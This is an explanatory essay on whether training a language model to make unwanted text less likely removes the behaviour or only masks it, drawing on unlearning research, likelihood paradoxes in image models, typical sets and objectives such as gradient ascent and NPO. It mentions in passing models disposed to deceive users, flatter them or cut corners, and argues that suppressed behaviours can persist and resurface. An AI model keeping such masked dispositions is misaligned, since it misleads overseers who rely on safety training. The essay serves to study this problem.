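# Does lowering a model's likelihood of unwanted text remove the underlying behaviour?

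## What does it mean to lower a text's likelihood, and what would count as removing a behaviour?

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. They learn to do this from huge collections of writing, which include things developers do not want the model to repeat, such as private addresses, copyrighted passages, insults and instructions for making weapons. Developers often respond by training the model further to lower the probability of examples of the unwanted text. Those examples then become rare in the model's output, but their rarity doesn't show whether the model has lost whatever produced them. The difference matters both for safety training, which is meant to change how a model behaves, and for "machine unlearning", which is meant to make a trained model forget chosen data.

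*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, and warns that people who treat the two as interchangeable misjudge what unlearning can do.

### How a model assigns probability to a text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

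$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Lowering the first logit by 3 reduces the first token's probability to 0.090 and raises the other two to 0.665 and 0.245, in the same ratio to each other as before. The total is still one, so the probability removed from the first token has moved to the other two. The first token's probability can't reach zero at any finite logit, because e to any finite power is positive.

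The likelihood of a whole text y after a prompt x is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers usually take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A text of 20 tokens with probability 0.5 each has a likelihood of about one in a million, a log-likelihood of −13.9 nats and a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a coin toss at every token. High perplexity means that the model gave the text's tokens low probabilities on average.

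All this concerns the scoring of a text that somebody already has. Getting new text out of the model takes a decoding rule. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Suppose the first token of an answer commits the model to refusing with probability 0.6 and to complying with probability 0.4. Under greedy decoding the model always refuses. Under sampling it complies in four runs out of ten, and a tester who tried only greedy decoding would report that the behaviour was absent. (A single text's likelihood is also a poor guide to what sampling turns up, since samples nearly always come from a large "typical set" of outputs, none of which need be the likeliest.)

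### A behaviour is a great many texts

Nobody who wants a model to stop explaining how to pick locks cares about one particular paragraph on lock-picking. They care about the behaviour, and a behaviour corresponds to a set B of texts, all the ones that would count as doing the thing. Its probability on a prompt is the sum over that set:

$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_{y \in B} P(y \mid x)$$

The members of the set compete for probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*, a study of multiple-choice tests. "Computer" and "PC" can express the same idea, but a fixed amount of probability is split between them, so each looks less likely than the idea is. When asked which North American country has the most people, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" became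 the more probable answer, though the model's knowledge of geography had not changed. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, the largest GPT-3 scored 33.2% when they took its most probable option as its answer, and 58.0% when they corrected for how common each option's wording was to begin with.

It is unclear how much of that gain comes from competing phrasings. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) show in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the competition cannot exceed the probability that falls outside the listed options. If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left, and the answer would not change even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle". They found that when the prompt included the options and two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the predictions of models trained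 to follow instructions. Competition is therefore a weaker explanation of wrong quiz answers than it first seemed. But an open-ended behaviour has no list of options to limit the competition, and only the sum over phrasings measures how often the behaviour will occur. That sum is hard to compute because, as Wiegreffe and colleagues note, the full list of equivalent phrasings is rarely known.

Suppose a behaviour has 1,000 phrasings, each with probability 0.0005 on some prompt, for a total of 0.50. Developers collect 50 of them and train the model until each is a hundred times less likely. Assume the freed probability spreads over all other texts in proportion to their existing probabilities, as in the three-token example.

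- The 50 listed texts fall from 0.025 in total to 0.00025. Each has lost ln 100, or 4.6 nats.
- All other texts together held 0.975 and now hold 0.99975, so each has grown by about 2.5%.
- The 950 unlisted phrasings grow with them, from 0.475 to 0.487.
- The behaviour's probability is now about 0.487, down from 0.50.

This makes the training examples much less likely but barely changes how often the model shows the behaviour in use. A tester would need roughly 12,000 samples from each version of the model to notice the difference with any confidence. Training harder on the same list does not help either, since reducing the likelihood of all 50 texts to zero still leaves the behaviour with a probability of 0.487. To get that below 1% this way, the developers would have to find and suppress about 990 of the 1,000 phrasings.

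In real networks, the same weights set the probability of every phrasing, so lowering the probability of 50 phrasings may also lower that of the other 950, as developers hope. It may also raise the probability of texts close to the listed ones. Common training losses act directly only on the listed texts, and the effect on other texts depends on how the model generalises, so developers need to measure the spillover rather than assume its size.

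Deciding what belongs in B is difficult and has to come first. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that is to "forget" bomb-making must forget only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. If it is to forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still mention that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital? Somebody has to choose a policy, because training data does not determine the answers.

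### Four things that people call forgetting

The lock-picking model could change in any of these respects, and papers use the word "forget" for all of them:

- the probability of one text after one prompt, which is what the training pushes on directly
- the probability of the behaviour after that prompt, summed over phrasings
- the disposition, meaning what the model tends to do across the whole range of conditions it may meet, including a question in Welsh, a request inside a short story, or a prompt that no tester thought of
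- the knowledge or capability that the behaviour draws on, such as how the pins in a lock cylinder work

A change to an item higher up the list does not necessarily change the items below it. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its makers must now undo that training. If the model stops answering the problems in that dataset, it may pass a benchmark. But it probably gained general mathematical skill from the data, and refusing those problems does not reduce that skill.

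A model can also lose a capability while keeping the related disposition. For example, it might still offer lock-picking advice after losing the knowledge that made the advice useful. That would be a decent outcome for weapons instructions, but not very reassuring for a tendency to deceive users.

### Suppression as a masked disposition

A thing can be disposed to do something without doing it. If a glass is packed in foam, it does not break when the box is dropped, but most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say the foam masks the glass's disposition to break, because it prevents the break without changing the glass itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces the example to Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, who used it against the simple theory that a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck.

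Suppression in a language model is masking in this sense. The behaviour stops appearing under the conditions people test, while whatever produces it remains. The essay *On Dispositional Masks* notes that bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass, so a record of what happened cannot settle whether a mask is present. Likewise, a month of harmless chat logs cannot settle whether a model's behaviour is masked.

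Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject this description. They hold that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. A developer could similarly argue that a model which refuses every ordinary request for the unwanted text has lost the only disposition that mattered. That is a reasonable goal when users cannot remove whatever makes the model refuse, but it is much less reassuring when anyone can download and alter the model's weights.

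David Manley and Ryan Wasserman hold that a thing has a disposition if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This account fits language models rather well, because testers can at least sample prompts and count how often the behaviour appears. The difficulty is how to weight the cases, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises for the theory in general. Testers would have to decide, for example, how much a prompt should count if only one user in a million would write it but that user is trying to build a weapon.

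The foam in the example sits outside the glass, whereas safety training changes the model's own weights. A closer analogy, proposed by the philosopher Lauren Ashwell in 2010, is a poisonous berry that people can swallow safely because its skin is indigestible. Philosophers disagree over whether an object can mask its own disposition in this way, but for a model the practical question is how much effort it takes to remove the mask. Some unlearning methods seem to mask knowledge rather than remove it. According to *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025), recent techniques often add incorrect or irrelevant information to obscure what the model knows, without removing that knowledge.

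### Comparison with a model that never learned it

The usual test of removal is to compare the model with a retrained control. This is a second model trained from scratch by the same procedure on the original data without the forget set (the texts whose influence is to be removed). Yoon and colleagues define machine unlearning by this standard and explicitly distinguish it from reducing the likelihood of a particular string.

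Because training involves chance, in the starting weights for example, one recipe yields a spread of possible models. Exact unlearning requires the spread of unlearned models to match the spread of retrained ones. A looser version allows a small gap, set by two numbers ε and δ. For every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{control} \in S] + \delta$$

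and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no result could be more than about 10.5% likelier for one model than for the other. That is a precise way of saying that no fair test can tell them apart.

Under this standard, the right score on questions about the forgotten material is usually not zero. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide one of the few measured examples in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents that a filter had flagged for biology relevant to weapons. They then tested the models on 868 four-option questions about such biology, after removing questions that other models could all answer from the options alone. The ordinary model scored 43.2% and the most strictly filtered one 34.7%, where guessing gives 25%. With the filtered model as the control, an unlearning method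 that lowered the ordinary model's score to 25% would have overshot, and one that made it refuse every question would have produced a model quite unlike the control. Even this control is imperfect, since the filter was a crude keyword list that removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them surely harmless.

The main objection to using a control as the standard is also that it can still produce the unwanted content, because the same facts may appear elsewhere in the data or the model may generalise to them. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like him. Someone who needs the model never to produce the content wants more than removal in this sense, and may have to add suppression. Yoon and colleagues accept this but reply that it is a different goal and deserves a different name. That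 seems right. Reliable suppression is sometimes what a developer needs, but it is not evidence that anything has been removed.

For large models the control hardly ever exists, partly because of cost. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs produced a small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, and took about 15,600 hours of computing on high-end chips, or five days on 128 of them. The contract for all their pretraining runs came to $476,000. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million and took around 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations, some 16,000 times as many as one of those smaller runs. Nobody will spend that again to check whether a model has forgotten something, let alone once for every deletion request. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible at this scale. Controls are cheaper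 when the unwanted data came in during a short final stage of training, because only that stage needs repeating, but *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) treats the control as typically unavailable even then.

The other obstacle is that a behaviour often has no forget set. Developers can delete a particular paper on virus design from the training data, but it is far less clear which documents taught a model to flatter its users or cut corners in its work. They can't retrain a model without those documents unless they can identify them, so in such cases the retrained control is a thought experiment, useful mainly for discouraging overstated claims.

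Yoon and colleagues point out that the well-known benchmarks TOFU and MUSE include a retrained model for comparison, while RWKU and WMDP do not, and instead measure how much the model's answers have changed or worsened. Some later studies have used TOFU but omitted its retrained model. As a substitute, Yoon and colleagues suggest a smaller retraining study or the last copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set. When neither is available, researchers look for signs that the behaviour has been masked rather than removed. They sample the model many times, read its internal activations with small trained classifiers, change the prompts, and train it a little further to see whether the behaviour comes back.

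## Why can a generative model give high likelihood to things it never produces?

Researchers need those further tests because a likelihood score can be a very poor guide to what a model will produce. The best-known demonstration comes from image models trained on one kind of picture and then used to score another kind.

### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihood to images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers that was not in the training data, than to CIFAR-10 images. This was a problem for engineers who had hoped to use low likelihood to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those unlike the training data, so that a system could decline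 to process them.

Each image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colour values per pixel). Many image models treat these numbers as continuous, so they compute a density, which is probability per unit of volume, rather than a probability. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values, so a lower figure means a more likely image. The study's main model was Glow, a "flow" model that turns an image into simple random noise by reversible steps and can therefore compute the image's density exactly.

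| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals, vehicles) | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

The gap of about one bit applies to each of an image's 3,072 values, so the CIFAR-10 model gave an average house number a log-likelihood some 3,300 bits (2,300 nats) higher than that of an average test photograph. Yet its samples never looked like house numbers.

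The whole spread of house-number scores was above the photographs' scores, so a few odd images did not cause the result. The same effect appeared in a variational autoencoder, which generates images from a compressed code, and in PixelCNN, which predicts one pixel value at a time much as a language model predicts tokens. Neither averaging five separately trained copies of Glow nor stopping training early made a difference. A Glow trained on house numbers did give the photographs of animals and vehicles lower likelihood, so the effect ran in only one direction. The likeliest inputs the researchers found for the CIFAR-10 model were images of a single colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

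Their explanation starts from a simplified Glow whose steps stretch or shrink volume by the same factor everywhere. They approximated its log-density around the average image x₀ with a second-order expansion. If the training data p* and the foreign data q have the same average, the difference in their expected scores is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

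where each Σ measures how widely a dataset spreads around that average. The log-density falls away from the centre on all sides, so whichever dataset strays less from the centre scores higher. House numbers have roughly the same average as the photographs and vary less in all three colour channels (variances of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1). In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. This predicts that fading an image towards grey should raise its likelihood, and it did, for both datasets.

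The researchers admit that their approximation is crude, and their derivation covers only the simplified model. But the failure also occurs without a deep network. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and got the same reversal. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5. The Gaussian's likelihood scored 0.02 against images of house numbers, meaning it ranked the CIFAR-10 image higher in only about 2% of pairs.

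### Why the likeliest output may never appear

Take 784 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard bell curve with mean zero and variance one. (The clothing and digit pictures have 784 pixels.) The log-density of the resulting point x is

$$\log p(x) = -392\log(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

which is highest at the centre, where every number is zero. In a typical draw each squared number contributes about one to ‖x‖², for a total near 784. Its log-density is therefore about 392 nats below the peak, which makes the centre some 10¹⁷⁰ times denser. And its distance from the centre is about √784, or 28 units. Nearly every draw lands between 26 and 30 units out, and none comes anywhere near the middle.

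A model can give high likelihood to things it never produces because the region where density is highest can have very little volume. Probability is density multiplied by volume, and in high dimensions volume grows very quickly with distance from the centre. In a 784-dimensional standard Gaussian, a thin shell 14 units from the centre is 10¹²⁸ times denser than an equally thin shell at 28 units but has 10²³⁶ times less volume, so samples fall in it about 10¹⁰⁸ times less often. If the 784 numbers are pixel brightnesses and zero means mid-grey, the likeliest picture is a plain grey square, yet every sample looks like static.

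The same thing happens with ordinary probabilities, which don't involve density or volume. If a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most likely sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 3×10⁻¹⁶. Any particular sequence with 70 heads has a probability of about 3×10⁻²⁷, lower by a factor of (7/3)³⁰, or roughly 10¹¹. But about 3×10²⁵ sequences have exactly 70 heads, and together they make up 8.7% of runs. Sequences with 60 to 80 heads make up about 98%. Someone who repeated the 100 tosses a trillion times would have about a 0.03% chance of ever seeing all heads.

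Information theory describes this with the typical set. For N independent draws from a distribution with entropy H (the average value of −log p), the typical set contains the sequences for which

$$H - \varepsilon \;\le\; -\frac{1}{N}\log p(x_1,\ldots,x_N) \;\le\; H + \varepsilon$$

For large enough N, a sequence of N samples falls in the typical set with probability above 1 − ε. This set contains the sequences whose negative log-likelihood per sample is close to the distribution's entropy. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has an entropy of 0.611 nats per toss. In 100 tosses, a sequence with 70 heads has exactly that negative log-likelihood per toss. A sequence of all heads has 0.357 nats per toss, so it is too likely to be typical.

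### Competing explanations of the house numbers

House-number images may have high likelihood but never be generated for the same reason as a sequence of all heads. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argued this in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* and built a test on it. The test averages the negative log-likelihoods of a batch of images and flags the batch if the average is too far above or below the model's entropy. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of house-number batches of two images and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

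The typicality test failed in other cases. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave NotMNIST, a set of images of letters, almost the same spread of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of letter batches even with 25 images in each. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the average score of CIFAR images was closer to the model's entropy than the average score of unseen faces was, so no threshold could have worked. Images unlike the training data can therefore be typical in this sense. The same problem arises with 100 flips of a fair coin. All 2¹⁰⁰ sequences have equal probability, so all heads is as typical as any other sequence, and a machine that prints all heads every time would pass the test.

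Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, trace the reversal to entropy instead. They start from an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem had applied to the problem earlier. For training data P, foreign data Q and a model P_θ,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log P_\theta] = D(Q\|P_\theta) - D(P\|P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model fits a distribution. A good model fits P closely and Q poorly, which pushes the difference up, as it should. But if the foreign data are much more uniform than the training data, H(Q) − H(P) is a large negative number and can outweigh the misfit. The coin shows this with a perfect model. Let P be the coin and Q a machine that always prints all heads. D(P‖P_θ) is zero, D(Q‖P_θ) is 35.7 nats, H(Q) is zero and H(P) is 61.1. The difference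 is −25.4 nats, which is the factor of 10¹¹ again.

Kim and Yoon tested the idea by adding faint random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. Without the noise, likelihood was almost always wrong, but it separated the two datasets almost perfectly once the noise's standard deviation exceeded roughly 0.01. They then built a detector that adds more noise to images that a separate pretrained network rates as less like the training data. It scored 0.99 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but the network's similarity score did slightly better on its own, so that figure is weak evidence about likelihood. A more informative variant discarded the image and gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength. It worked just as well, so the likelihood evidently responded to how noisy the input was and hardly at all to what it depicted.

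Typicality was also unreliable in their comparison. Two typicality scores reached 0.93 and 0.89 at separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, compared with 0.026 for plain likelihood. At separating CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces, the same two got 0.38 and 0.36, which is worse than both guessing and plain likelihood (0.63).

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) object to this reasoning in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. All heads is a rare but possible outcome of flipping the coin, whereas they argue that the process that produced CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, even with infinitely many samples. The house number's true likelihood would then be zero, and a model that gives it a high likelihood is wrong. They add that if the two kinds of image did overlap, no method could separate them without error, and a wrong model might detect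 out-of-distribution images better than a perfect one.

Such a mistake would barely affect the training loss, so training would do little to correct it. A model that put a millionth of its probability on house numbers would lose about a millionth of a nat on the average training photograph. Misestimation is therefore quite plausible, though the premise that house numbers have zero true likelihood is open to dispute. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that even the slightest Gaussian noise in either dataset makes its density positive everywhere.

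Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, agree that house numbers and photographs don't overlap but doubt that poor fit explains the high likelihoods. They found that a flow trained on images of clothing gave its own samples notably lower likelihood than it gave handwritten digits. A model can't misestimate its own distribution, so something other than poor fit must explain why it gives high likelihood to images it doesn't produce.

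Their explanation is based on volume. Simple images vary in fewer independent ways than complex ones, so they lie along a thinner sheet within the space of all possible images. Because a thin sheet has so little volume, a model can give it high density but almost no total probability. Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main one has width σ in two directions and a much smaller width ε in the third. The other has a tiny weight δ, with width σ in one direction and ε in the other two. Its peak is denser than the main one's whenever ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁷, its peak is ten times denser, but it supplies only one sample in a million.

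They turned this into a detector that accepts an image only if both its likelihood and the estimated number of directions in which it can vary under the model are high. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC against house numbers from 0.063 to 0.936. The AUROC against celebrity faces rose only from 0.391 to 0.655, so thinness can't be the full explanation. One of their two ways of estimating the number of directions also gives very different values from older methods.

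Le Lan and Dinh's own complaint is that density depends on how one writes the data down. Suppose a workshop cuts squares whose sides are uniformly distributed between zero and one metre. Measured by side, a 10-centimetre square and a one-metre square have equal density. Measured by area, the small square is ten times denser, because squaring crowds the small values together. The squares themselves are the same. In general, if f is a reversible recoding of x,

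$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

"Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection" proves that for almost any ranking of points, some reversible recoding of the data makes the density follow that ranking, even when the model is perfect. It also shows how to swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Density alone therefore can't identify anomalies. It is less clear that the choice of coordinates explains why image models give house numbers higher likelihood than the kind of images they were trained on, because PixelCNN shows the same reversal even though it assigns probabilities rather than densities to whole-number pixel values.

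Much of this disagreement comes from conflating two questions: how a model can give high likelihood to something it never produces, and why trained networks do this with house numbers in particular. Volume and entropy answer the first, and the coin example shows that this can happen without any error by the model. On the second, the evidence suggests that networks learn local texture much better than subject matter. Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier findings that flows rely heavily on correlations between neighbouring pixels, which smooth, simple images share with photographs. That is a kind of misestimation, so Zhang and colleagues are probably partly right.

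### How little a rare kind of output shows up in likelihood

Average likelihood can also stay high while a model's output becomes almost entirely bad. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, describe a model that draws from an excellent image model p 1% of the time and from pure noise q the other 99%. Almost everything it produces is rubbish. But for any image x,

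$$\log[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)] \;\ge\; \log p(x) - \log 100$$

so the mixture never scores more than 4.61 nats below the excellent model. For images of CIFAR-10's size, the scores of competing models can differ by thousands of nats. The converse failure is as easy to build. A model that stores its training images and adds imperceptible noise to them produces lovely pictures and gives new images terrible likelihood.

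The inequality also applies to text. Suppose a model writes insulting replies every time, and further training cuts this to 1% of the time without altering its choice of insults. Each insulting reply becomes at most 100 times less likely, a loss of 4.6 nats of log-likelihood. Over 500 tokens, that is 0.009 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to 10.09. Users would notice the change in behaviour at once, but it would barely show on a plot of perplexity. For a 20-token reply, the same loss would raise perplexity by 26%, so the problem is worst for long texts.

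In the lock-picking example, each of the 50 listed texts also lost 4.6 nats, but the behaviour hardly changed. The same drop in likelihood can therefore accompany a near-total change in behaviour or almost none, depending on whether it extends to every text of that kind. A developer can compute the drop exactly, because scoring a fixed text involves no chance, but it is hard to know what the drop means. For example, a slight shift in style that made every token 1% less likely would lower the log-likelihood of a 500-token text by five nats and might leave the insults as frequent as ever.

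Theis and colleagues went on to show that a component which supplies 1% of samples can still take over when the input suits it. Given some observed data x, the weight of p in the mixture's predictions becomes

$$\alpha = \sigma\big(\ln p(x) - \ln q(x) - \ln 99\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. They had in mind tasks such as filling in missing pixels, where the good component's rarity does no harm because the visible pixels fit it so much better than they fit noise.

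When the component is unwanted instead of good, the same formula shows that a rare behaviour can become likely after a short opening. The formula applies to language models because any model's distribution over texts splits into texts that show a behaviour and texts that don't. Suppose 1% of the texts a model generates show the behaviour, and each token of some opening is twice as likely in those texts as in the rest. After seven such tokens, the chance that the text will go on to show the behaviour is 56%, and after 20 it is 99.99%. This calculation covers openings that are part of the model's own output. The model has learned to answer a user's prompt rather than continue it, so experiments are needed to find out how far a prompt has a similar effect.

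### The likeliest text is dull

In language models too, the most probable text differs from what people write. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) note that a translation model's most probable output is often the empty string, and that methods which search for high-probability text produce bland, generic writing. People tend to prefer less probable text produced by sampling.

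They proposed that text seems human when its information content, −log p, is close to the model's entropy. Text far above that level is hard to follow, and text far below it is boring. To test this, they generated stories with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and news summaries with another model, BART, using several decoding methods from greedy search to plain sampling. Five annotators rated each of the more than 3,000 outputs. The researchers estimated the model's entropy for each prompt from 100 samples.

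In the story task, human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated texts were mostly too probable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings than the rest. The study covered only English and two models that are now old. Its finding is also a correlation, and making a bad text less probable wouldn't make it good. Meister and colleagues say the link to typical sets is only a resemblance, because the theorem needs a process whose statistics stay steady over time and text generation doesn't qualify.

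Perplexity is easy to game as a measure of quality. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, real runs of flips have a perplexity of about 1.84 under the true model, while a generator that prints only heads scores 1.43. Lower scores are better, so ranking generators by perplexity would favour the one that never produces a realistic sequence. Similarly, a text generator that repeats safe phrases can score better than a person writing normally.

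### What carries over to language models

Some of the image debate doesn't apply to text, because a language model assigns actual probabilities to sequences of tokens. A change of units can't reorder these probabilities, so Le Lan and Dinh's proof doesn't directly apply. They note that a milder form of the problem remains, because someone has to decide how to split text into tokens and which texts count as the same. They also observe that recoding doesn't change the probability of a whole region, but someone must first define the region. For a language model, that means deciding which texts belong to the behaviour.

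The same counting argument applies to text. A 500-token answer with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, yet a chatbot may routinely write answers of that kind. An unwanted behaviour can therefore be common even if each known example of it has a tiny likelihood, just as 70 heads is the most common result even though each sequence with 70 heads is very unlikely.

Short, near-certain answers are different. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" 97% of the time, the likeliest answer is also the typical one, and its likelihood is very nearly the probability of the behaviour. The same goes for a memorised phone number or password, where only one string counts. Lowering that string's likelihood to almost nothing does stop the model from printing it after that prompt. So the mismatch between likelihood and output is mild for unlearning a single secret, and severe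 for something like flattery, which a model can express in countless ways. (Whether the model still holds the secret is another matter, and the likelihood after one prompt can't answer it.)

Unlike with these image models, users supply part of a language model's text. The model may readily finish a sentence that it would never begin, if somebody else writes the opening. In the experiments above, an image that a flow never samples stays unseen, so "never produced" is a stronger assurance for images than for text.

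The house-number results are only analogical evidence about a model's dispositions. Nobody had trained those models to produce house numbers and then tried to stop them, so the experiments can't show what happens inside a network when training makes an output less likely. Nalisnick and colleagues did mention that other researchers had reduced the reversal by showing a model outliers during training, which at least suggests that training can correct the scores it directly targets. How far the correction spreads beyond those targets depends on the objective and the network, so it can't be worked out from the coin example.

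## Which objectives lower the likelihood of unwanted text, and what do they guarantee?

An objective is a formula that turns the model's probabilities into a single number, the loss, which training reduces through many small changes to the weights. What an objective guarantees depends on which probabilities give the lowest loss and on what can still vary once the model reaches it. The guarantee also depends on whether the objective scores texts chosen in advance or texts the model writes during training.

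### Unlikelihood training

An early loss of this kind was aimed at repetition, not at dangerous content. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, found that 43% of the short word sequences in their model's greedy output were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their remedy adds a term to ordinary next-token training. At each position t they draw up a set C of tokens to discourage, and the loss is

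$$L_t = -\alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big) \;-\; \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The last term is the ordinary likelihood loss, which falls as the true next token gains probability. The sum is the unlikelihood term, and α sets its weight. In the paper, C contains the tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the true next token.

The unlikelihood term reaches its minimum of zero only when every token in the list C has zero probability after that exact prefix. It doesn't penalise a synonym outside C, but the ordinary likelihood term does steer the freed probability towards the true next token.

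These prefixes all come from the training corpus, while a model in use has to continue its own text. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a version in which the model writes a continuation and the loss penalises any token in it that belongs to a repeated sequence. This version reduced repetition substantially in under 1,500 updates.

### Gradient ascent, with and without a retain term

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set F, in the hope of undoing what the model learned from it. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x. The loss is the average log-likelihood of the listed answers:

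$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\,[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

This loss has no lowest value, so someone has to decide when to stop training. Cutting an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by 6.9, and cutting it further to one in a billion lowers it by another 6.9.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to decide when to stop gradient ascent. It used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. When a model was trained to forget 1% of them, it came closest to the retrained control at the sixth training step, then deteriorated drastically. The best stopping point followed no clear pattern across tasks. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a model can produce when training continues past that point. Asked about the professions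 of an invented author's parents, the model repeated the word "always". Yet it scored 0.00 on all three of the benchmark's forgetting measures, where lower is better.

Gradient difference adds a retain set R, made of texts on which the model should stay good:

$$L_{GD} = L_{GA} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R}\,[-\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

The new term can't go below zero, but the ascent term can fall without limit, so the sum still has no minimum. The number λ sets the weight of the new term. With λ at 5, a change that raises the average loss on the retained texts by one nat still reduces the total loss if it lowers the log-likelihood of the forget set by more than five nats. Li and colleagues report that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates, so general performance still suffers. The formula doesn't include texts that are in neither set.

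### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as a fix for the missing floor. It compares the model with a reference model, a frozen copy from before the unlearning began:

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The loss approaches zero as the listed answers become impossible. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each text:

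$$W = \frac{2\,\pi^{\beta}}{\pi^{\beta} + \pi_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

The weight NPO gives a text's gradient starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely than under the reference model. When a text is 100 times less likely, its weight is 0.02 at a β of 1 and 0.77 at a β of 0.1. But the likelihood of a whole answer often falls by far more than a factor of 100, and even at a β of 0.1, a drop of 50 nats in log-likelihood reduces the weight to 0.013. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

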